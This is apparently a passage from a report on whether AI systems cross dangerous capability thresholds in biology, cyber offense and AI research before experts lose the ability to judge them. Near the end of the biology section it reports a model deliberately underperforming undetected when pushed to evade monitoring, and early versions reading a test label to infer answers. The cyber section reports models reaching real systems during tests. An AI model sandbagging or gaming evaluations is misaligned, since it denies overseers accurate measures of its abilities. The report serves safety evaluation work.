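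Other errors are harder to see. Lean and its main mathematical library define division by zero as zero, and with natural numbers 3 − 5 is also zero, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the proof may be trivial. Someone also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom. These checks require expertise, but the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

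Experts can also learn to follow proofs they didn't find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. She worked with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. Aaronson thinks she probably now understands the proof as well as anyone does, and she has explained it to others at a whiteboard. Experts can therefore become able to judge more as they learn from what AI systems produce. But understanding this proof took some of the best specialists in the world, and a danger test may not be able to wait for people like them.

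Formal proof is of little use for assessing most dangerous capabilities, because nobody knows how to state the relevant claims in a formal language. For example, whether instructions would enable a beginner to make a pathogen depends on facts about beginners and laboratories. There is also no formal test of whether a research question is worth asking. Cyber offense is closer to mathematics, since an exploit that runs is proof of skill.

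### Grading with help from AI

Experts who cannot keep up alone might keep up with help from the systems themselves. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this that became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than non-experts in some respects but experts are better still. The non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help, and the researchers score those answers against the experts' judgment.

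In a simple 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues had participants answer difficult exam questions, and questions about long passages they didn't have time to read, while talking with a chatbot that was often wrong. The participants did better than either they or the chatbot did alone. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, two AI models argued for opposing answers about a passage that the human judges could not see. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate.

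These experiments are evidence that people can grade somewhat beyond their own knowledge. But sandwiching requires experts who know more than the model, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the assisted answers are right. Researchers can therefore test the method only below the limit of expert judgment. It might fail above that limit, because a model much better than the judges might also be much better at misleading them.

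By 2026, experts were themselves working with AI help. The physics auditors read AI-written reviews, STOC reviewers may use language models, and Moshkovitz used Astra to study a proof from the company that made Astra. None of these cases had a group of better experts who could say how much the help improved their judgment. The physics audit took one useful precaution in two of its six tests by requiring reviewers to outline their own approach to a problem before reading the reference solution. Asking experts for a verdict before and after they see the AI's view would also show how often it changes their minds, though not whether their judgment improves.

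### Signs that the limit is near

Evaluators might notice that a system is nearing the limit of expert judgment if graders start to agree less often. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, two reviewers examined 196 of the rejected answers and gave the same verdict on 140 of them, or 71%. In 34 of the 56 conflicts, one reviewer blamed the question or its key and the other blamed the automatic grader, so neither blamed the model. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases, so their agreement on that point was 89%. Because the agreement rate depends on the categories used, evaluators would need to keep the same categories for years to detect a decline. High agreement can also mislead, because graders may share a mistaken assumption or may all have read the same AI review.

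A rising cost per graded answer is another possible sign. The physics auditors reviewed only 56 of the 70 challenges in one test because they lacked enough people with the right expertise. In *TheoPhysEval*, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day. At $100 an hour, an expert who spent eight hours solving a problem independently would cost $800, more than 340 times as much as Astra's answer. But costs can also rise because evaluators choose harder questions or specialists charge more, and they can fall after a system passes the limit of expert judgment if people stop checking answers themselves and leave the work to AI.

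Evaluators can also track how often disputes end in the system's favor, as almost all did in *TheoPhysEval*. A high rate is mainly a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than the people who write the answer keys. If the keys are wrong 5% of the time and the system 2%, most disputes will go the system's way even if experts can judge every one correctly. When experts discover that they were wrong and can explain why, they can still judge the system's answers. It is more serious if they concede without finding an error of their own, because they may be deferring to a system with a good record.

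Disputes that nobody can settle, such as those over some of the 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam, are a better warning. A badly worded question can be impossible to settle at any level of expertise, so it needs rewriting. If a clear question still divides the best available specialists after weeks of work, that suggests the limit of what experts can judge is close.

Evaluators could test the graders more directly by planting errors in otherwise correct answers. If graders found 90% of the planted errors one year and 60% of similarly difficult ones the next, their judgment would be failing in a way that agreement and cost might not reveal. But people, or AI systems they understand, have to invent the errors, so graders could do well on them and still miss the mistakes of a more capable system.

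## In biology, did the threshold come while experts could still judge?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both turned on stricter safeguards against biological misuse without having established that their models had crossed the threshold. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard of protection against skilled attackers outside governments. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did. It could rule out only the need for an even stricter standard.

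According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put the standard in place when its latest model did not yet require it. The safeguards include programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block help with weapons. These programs target long chains of assistance and are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. The safeguards also include more than 100 security controls that make the model harder to steal.

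In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which Fortune (2025) reported was the first product the company had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It said the same about GPT-5 in August. A year later, OpenAI was also treating new versions of GPT-5.6 as High.

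OpenAI's position had hardly changed when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 14 months after ChatGPT agent came out. It again treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, noting that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", and it concluded that Astra was below the Critical level. In the same document, OpenAI said Astra had reached Critical in cyber offense, so it was willing to declare a threshold crossed when it thought it had the evidence.

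One possible explanation is that the models had outrun the biologists who were examining them. The tests themselves give little support to that idea.

### Questions that most virologists get wrong

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

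SecureBio gave the test to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI estimates that the 80th percentile among them was 31%, and uses that as the score that would suggest High capability. Astra scored 56%.

The experts' 22% average understates their knowledge, because they get credit for a question only if they judge every statement in it correctly. On a question with six statements, a virologist who judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, gets all six right only about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). By the same arithmetic, Astra's score corresponds to judging about 91% of statements correctly. Astra's lead is real, but the virologists also know a good deal about the subject.

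The virologists were also answering the questions, which is usually harder than grading someone else's answers. Grading depends on an answer key from the people who wrote and reviewed the questions, and that key could contain mistakes, as the key to Humanity's Last Exam did. Such mistakes may account for some of the 44% of questions that Astra missed.

Other testers have found the same lead over experts. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of results. According to the law firm CMS, the institute found that models outperform PhD-level baselines in biology on questions about general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model beat every previously tested model on three of four knowledge tests.

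Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. On two of its other biology tests, SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper bound. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about know-how that rarely appears in print, Astra got 38 right (63%) and six wrong, and declined to answer 16 fully. Counting those 16 as correct raises its score to 90%. The expert mark was 80%, or 48 questions, so Astra would pass if it could answer ten of the 16 correctly. It probably could, given its record on the questions it did answer. The remaining uncertainty comes from its safety training, not from any weakness in the graders, and testing a version of the model trained without refusals would remove most of it.

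The expert marks are also less reliable than they look. On another of OpenAI's tests, scientists with doctorates wrote 156 questions about errors in procedures they had used themselves. Astra scored 48% against a mark of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts. The 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third-best score, so a different 12 could have moved the mark considerably. On a fourth test, on commonly published procedures, Astra scored 41% against a mark of 54% set by 19 scientists. It would be odd for a model to be better than experts at unpublished procedures and worse at published ones, so the difference may come from the questions or the people who took each test.

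OpenAI found that Astra scored above the mark on three of the four tests when it counted refusals as successes. OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become saturated, meaning they can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and is considering retiring them. Even a perfect score on all four would not show whether a beginner could do the work with the model's help.

### Novices in the laboratory

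The most direct evidence on that question comes from a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause any known disease.

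One group of 76 people had the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three central tasks.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five did in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, so the main result is very weak evidence either way. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

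Other measures favored the AI group slightly. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers also broke the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

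The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely for these people and models, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none. Even a precise figure would not have settled the matter, because, as Hong and colleagues note, there is no consensus on how much help for novices counts as meaningful. If the true figure were 1.4, people who agreed about every fact would still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

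The AI group could use Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had turned on ASL-3, and later GPT-5. The trial therefore tested some of the models the developers had been unsure about. The results came out in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4. Before then, developers had little comparable evidence. Hong and colleagues describe earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work, including one by Anthropic, as rare and either short or limited to ten people or fewer, or both. Most public studies with human participants had tested planning and looking things up.

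### Why the written tests and the trial disagree

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a much bigger effect. It also compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, but all the tasks were on a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. The one exception was a test with long written answers, where the two groups did about equally well.

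These results barely overlap with those of the laboratory trial. If novices start at 5%, the range for the computer tasks starts at a 2.4-fold improvement, while the range for a typical laboratory task reaches up to 2.6-fold.

Hong and colleagues suggest two main reasons why models that do so well on written tests helped so little in the laboratory. First, experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. Second, participants may not have known how to use the models effectively. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more were no more successful at growing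 cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

Neither reason fully explains the gap, because the people in the computer study were novices too and AI helped them a great deal. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the physical work. Laboratory skill is partly tacit, meaning people learn it by doing or watching and have trouble putting it into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A laboratory task also lasts for days, and one mistake can ruin it, whereas a wrong answer on a written test affects only that question.

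Tacit skill is hard to test on paper. OpenAI hypothesizes that practical laboratory knowledge, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices, and it tests models for this knowledge with written questions. Those questions can cover only the part that someone has written down. Correct answers are good evidence that a model knows what a practiced scientist would say about a failed experiment, but weaker evidence that a beginner could use the advice.

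Experts also misjudged which tasks beginners would find hard. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures were much too high. Growing cells was expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The people who misjudged this could presumably have graded every answer the models gave, but they were wrong about how beginners learn, and a test of the model alone cannot correct that.

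A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test matters most for people with some training, who can ask good questions and recognize bad advice, while the trial is better evidence about beginners working alone. The trial may overstate the danger because it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and fit the whole process together. It may also understate the danger, since real attackers could work as a team, take longer than eight weeks and use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

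### How large a trial would settle it?

Better evidence is hard to get because it requires much larger trials. Suppose 6.6% of people complete the tasks with the internet alone, as in Active Site's trial, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If AI doubled the completion rate, a standard sample-size formula gives about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. If AI raised the rate 1.4-fold, researchers would need about 1,600 in each group, all of them in a laboratory for eight weeks.

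Detecting a large effect takes far fewer participants. If AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 60%, fewer than 20 people in each group would probably be enough. Trials are therefore least informative when a model is close to the threshold, and become clearer once it is well past. It is somewhat reassuring that even a small study would show a dramatic change in what beginners can do, but a developer that waited for such a result would be acting late.

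Safety also limits what trials can test, whatever their budget. Researchers can ask beginners to produce a harmless virus, but specialists then have to judge how much harder a dangerous one would be, and no ethical trial can check that judgment directly.

When models crossed the novice threshold, if they have, is therefore unknown. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggests that that model had not crossed it. If later models have, they did so while virologists could still write hard questions, find errors in a procedure and assess the samples that beginners produced. That supports the bare ordering claim for this threshold. The record on the more useful form of the claim is mixed. Developers brought out a stronger model before the effect had been measured, but they had safeguards ready on time because they did not wait for the measurement.

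A skeptic could fairly reply that, for a government that wants proof before it acts, it hardly matters whether people cannot tell if a model has crossed the threshold because its answers are too advanced or because the trials are too small. But the reason does matter for deciding what to do next. Larger trials with better-trained participants could reduce the present uncertainty about beginners, but they would not help with a design that no specialist can assess.

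### Designs that only an assay can judge

Such designs already exist in ordinary protein research. Scientists often want a small protein that will attach to a particular target, for instance to block a receptor involved in a disease. Even a specialist cannot reliably tell by looking at a proposed design whether it will attach, but can find out by running an assay, a laboratory test that measures some property of a sample.

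In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed small proteins for five targets, while specialized biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned parts of antibodies and similar proteins that already worked, which is easier than starting with only the target. In one set, 128 of 182 sequences (70%) bound, and in another, 179 of 272 (66%) did.

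The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported a 19% success rate on its own task. The two figures come from different experiments, so they only roughly indicate which system is better. But researchers could count the successes without understanding the designs. The 287 failures had also passed screening by specialized models, so those models could not reliably predict the outcome either.

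Assays are especially valuable because computer-only tests can mislead. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's latest internal model scored 43.7% on a computer-scored design test, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but laboratory experiments have yet to confirm the advantage. In earlier work on protein engineering, OpenAI described computer-only tests of protein models as "often of limited value", because better scores may not lead to more useful proteins.

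For harmless proteins, then, people can still measure a system's ability after they can no longer judge its designs by eye. This does not hold for the higher biological thresholds, which concern new kinds of weapon, because the decisive assay would require someone to make the weapon that the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

OpenAI avoids this problem by using experiments that scientists have already done. For its Critical level, it asks models to predict laboratory measurements they have not seen, most of them unpublished, and compares the predictions with the real results. One dataset came from academics who used viruses that could not reproduce to study how bat coronavirus proteins interact with the cells of various mammals. OpenAI sets a threshold score for each test and runs it on both the model and a version without the usual refusals. The table gives the better score.

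| What the model has to predict | Mark for concern | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How single changes affect the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well coronavirus proteins work with the receptors of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

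All four scores fall short of the marks, which is OpenAI's main reason for concluding that Astra is not Critical in biology. On the first test, Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Each prediction can be checked against measurements, so no expert has to grade it. Experts still have to decide where to set the marks and whether the tests measure anything relevant to designing a weapon. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside specialists for three of the marks and used expert guidance for the other. It calls the marks preliminary and says three of them were difficult to set. Nobody knows how a model with Critical capability in biology would score, because no such model has been seen.

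A test that OpenAI is now retiring shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to find which of five proteins bound to a target, without being told that only one did. Astra scored 0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and a mark of 30%. Naming one protein at random would average 20%, so the zero may reflect how many proteins Astra named more than its knowledge of biology. Some early versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test's software that only one answer was correct.

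OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. There is no sign that it did so on the biology tests, but the evidence that it is below the Critical level is its low scores, and a model hiding its ability would also score low.

Past experiments are also limited to what somebody has already made and measured. OpenAI acknowledges that the coronavirus data cover existing proteins with no new mutations, and are less directly relevant to a threat than the design problem they stand in for. If a model proposed something unlike anything in the data, specialists would have to judge it by reading the design, and that is when their judgment is least reliable.

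## In cyber offense, can people still tell how capable a system is?

Evaluators can usually run a safe, conclusive test of whether a cyberattack works, but nobody can do that for a new biological weapon. They install real software on an isolated computer and let a model attack it. An exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw, either gives the attacker access or doesn't, so even someone who could never have found the flaw can confirm the result.

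Software does much of this checking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic concentrates on flaws in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool can separate real flaws from imagined ones. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

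Security tests don't always keep models isolated from real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during such tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Even so, the claim that AI reaches dangerous capability thresholds before it exceeds expert judgment should hold better in cyber offense than in any other domain.

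### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which a model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden item called a flag. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 70 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

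AISI also estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the horizon would take about 26 months to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task, so the tasks should have been long enough to measure the best models until late 2027.

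By May 2026, AISI's cyber tasks were almost too easy to measure the most capable models. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. They did this even though AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models, but the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

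A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

| Range | Planted route for the attacker? | Earlier result | Later result |
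|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of it finished 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Mythos Preview failed in April 2026 | The newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt | GPT-6 Astra finished 11 of 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

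Zero Energy, the hardest of the three ranges, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes stronger security controls than in The Last Ones. The models had to recover an encoded administrator password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

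AISI could tell at once that the models had solved Zero Energy, but it had not expected them to. It had spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer. If the February trend had merely continued, the models' time horizon would have roughly doubled while AISI was building the test. AISI also cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges, so the results show that progress was rapid but not how large it was.

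### Flaws that nobody had found

Evaluators can avoid running out of test questions by asking models to find new flaws in real software. This also rules out a model having remembered a published answer. Anthropic began doing this because Mythos Preview had reached the top of most of the company's existing tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of cyber tests.

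Over several weeks, a small team at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, or previously unknown flaws. The model found and exploited them in every major operating system and every major web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

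Anthropic could also measure the improvement over its previous model, Opus 4.6. In one test, the models tried to write working exploits for Firefox flaws that the developers had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst failure they could cause, from a basic crash at level one to complete control of the program at level five. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level three, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched targets.

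OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. As a similar precaution against remembered answers, OpenAI then built a version with 20 newer serious flaws, made public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. An outside assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also describes a previously unknown flaw that Astra found in a widely used database system and turned into a working exploit.

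### When developers declared a threshold crossed

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber offense, and it later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. In August it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical capability, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model on September 3 with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In November it rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical as well, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In biology, by contrast, OpenAI has suspected for more than a year that models may have reached High, but has not confirmed it.

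A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if, without human help, it can either develop exploits for unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems or carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target. In tests by OpenAI's experts, Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating, particularly on the second condition.

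Even with evidence this good, someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and whether a strategy is novel, and those decisions affect when a model is judged to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's April findings about Mythos Preview came close to meeting OpenAI's first condition, five months before OpenAI declared one of its own models Critical. But Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit for a flaw it found in software used to run virtual machines. Two competent evaluators could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model was Critical.

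Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company did not have to settle that question, but it still held Mythos Preview back from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of important companies and open-source developers so they could start fixing flaws before similar models became widely available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to combine individual exploits into complete attacks.

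Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. Similar scores are hard to interpret when both models are near the top of the scale. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, improved modestly on cyber tests according to Epoch AI, but a model cannot improve much on tests that its predecessor nearly completed.

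### Can people keep up with the findings?

Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that appeared to be of high or critical severity. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed, and were within one level of it in 98%.

This is good evidence that specialists could still assess the model's findings, and that most of the findings were sound. It is weaker evidence that the model can distinguish severe flaws from minor ones. Anthropic sends contractors the flaws that look most severe, so many of the 198 ratings were probably near the top of the scale, where a reviewer and a model would often agree by chance. Seeing the model's rating first could also influence a reviewer. Severity is also partly a matter of opinion, because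 even when a crash is confirmed, its importance depends on who uses the software and how easily an attacker can reach the flaw.

The number of findings is a bigger problem than their difficulty. If a contractor needed two hours per report (an invented figure), 5,000 reports would take 10,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for five people. By April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic may eventually have to relax its requirements for human review.

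AISI had a similar experience when it used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems. Every model found something worth fixing, but separating the important findings from the noise took more human time than any other step and required the most experienced engineers. AI can make flaws easier to find and still leave those engineers with more to check.

Maintainers have since become much faster. In November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A backlog also matters less for measuring capability than for defense, because reviewers can judge capability from a sample of the reports, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

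Outsiders have more trouble checking these claims, because a developer that published details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing the text would almost certainly change the code. Once Anthropic releases a report, readers can calculate its hash and confirm that the company already had that exact document in April. Until then, they have to trust Anthropic's description.

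### What a failure leaves open

Being able to confirm that a model succeeded at a task doesn't make it easier to show that a model lacks an ability. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. A newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower by May. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

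Bad luck can also hide an ability. If a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, it will fail every attempt in about one of every nine ten-attempt tests. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running more attempts. AISI calls even the successful Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling".

Some successes may reflect an easier test. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, even though the security company SpecterOps had helped build the network and the NCSC had helped review its design. The results therefore don't show whether the models could escape detection or cause real damage on a live network.

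The consulting firm Booz Allen tried to make its tests more realistic, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. It tested models on a defended network and gave credit for what it could confirm from traffic records and security logs, regardless of what the models reported. The models had none of the supporting software that attackers normally use, so a low score might still understate the danger.

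AISI plans to add active monitoring and incident response to its ranges. Evaluators could also have one AI system attack a network while another defends it, much as chess programs play each other, so the test would get harder as the defenders improved. People would still have to judge whether the simulated network resembled a real hospital's or bank's closely enough for the results to apply there.

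### From successful attacks to harm

People can go on measuring whether models can break into a given system, how often and at what cost, however capable the models become. They still have to judge how much harm this would cause, which depends on who gets the model, what they want, how quickly companies fix their software and how well defenders use AI themselves.

It matters who uses a system, because a model that works alone can replace skill as well as add to it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which both novices and people with technical backgrounds struggled with difficult capture-the-flag tasks when given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. RAND reports that people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of these tasks using AI agents. But it notes that tests of offense alone leave out the help that AI gives defenders.

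Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because they can use models to fix bugs before releasing their software, although the transition may be "tumultuous". Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. Both could be right about different periods. A better test of AI hacking ability would not settle the disagreement, since much of it is about how organizations will behave.

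Evidence from actual attacks is still hard to interpret. In September and again in early November, officials had seen record numbers of patches without a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both can be true because attackers can use AI more often without the total number of attacks rising as much. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and attributed the rise largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers can therefore do more damage without the advanced abilities that Zero Energy measures.

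The official forecasts are also expressed as judgments. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. By December the agency was describing recent progress as a "major step change" in offensive capability. Neither statement gives an expected number of attacks or amount of damage that anyone could later check against events.

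How long defenders have to respond may also depend little on whether experts can still measure what a model can do. On AISI's 70 tasks, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, matched the best closed models of four to five months earlier. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The gap is wider on the cyber ranges, and AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. If they do, restricting access to a dangerous model gives defenders less than half a year to fix their systems.

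## In AI research, do the threshold and the limit of judgment arrive together?

Evaluators can quickly tell whether a cyberattack on a test network worked. The thresholds for AI research are harder to test because they mostly concern how fast a whole company makes progress, which can't be reproduced on an isolated computer. Graders are also less able to judge a system than they are in biology. Virologists can judge whether a system brings beginners up to a level that virologists passed long ago, but a system crosses Anthropic's or Google's automation threshold by doing the work of the researchers who would grade it. A system that can do that work may speed up every later advance, including those that take AI beyond expert judgment.

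In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI research. The company and its outside reviewers had evidence ranging from timed programming tasks to staff polls, and not all of it supported the same conclusion.

### Tasks that take people days

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which AISI also uses for cyber offense. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half.

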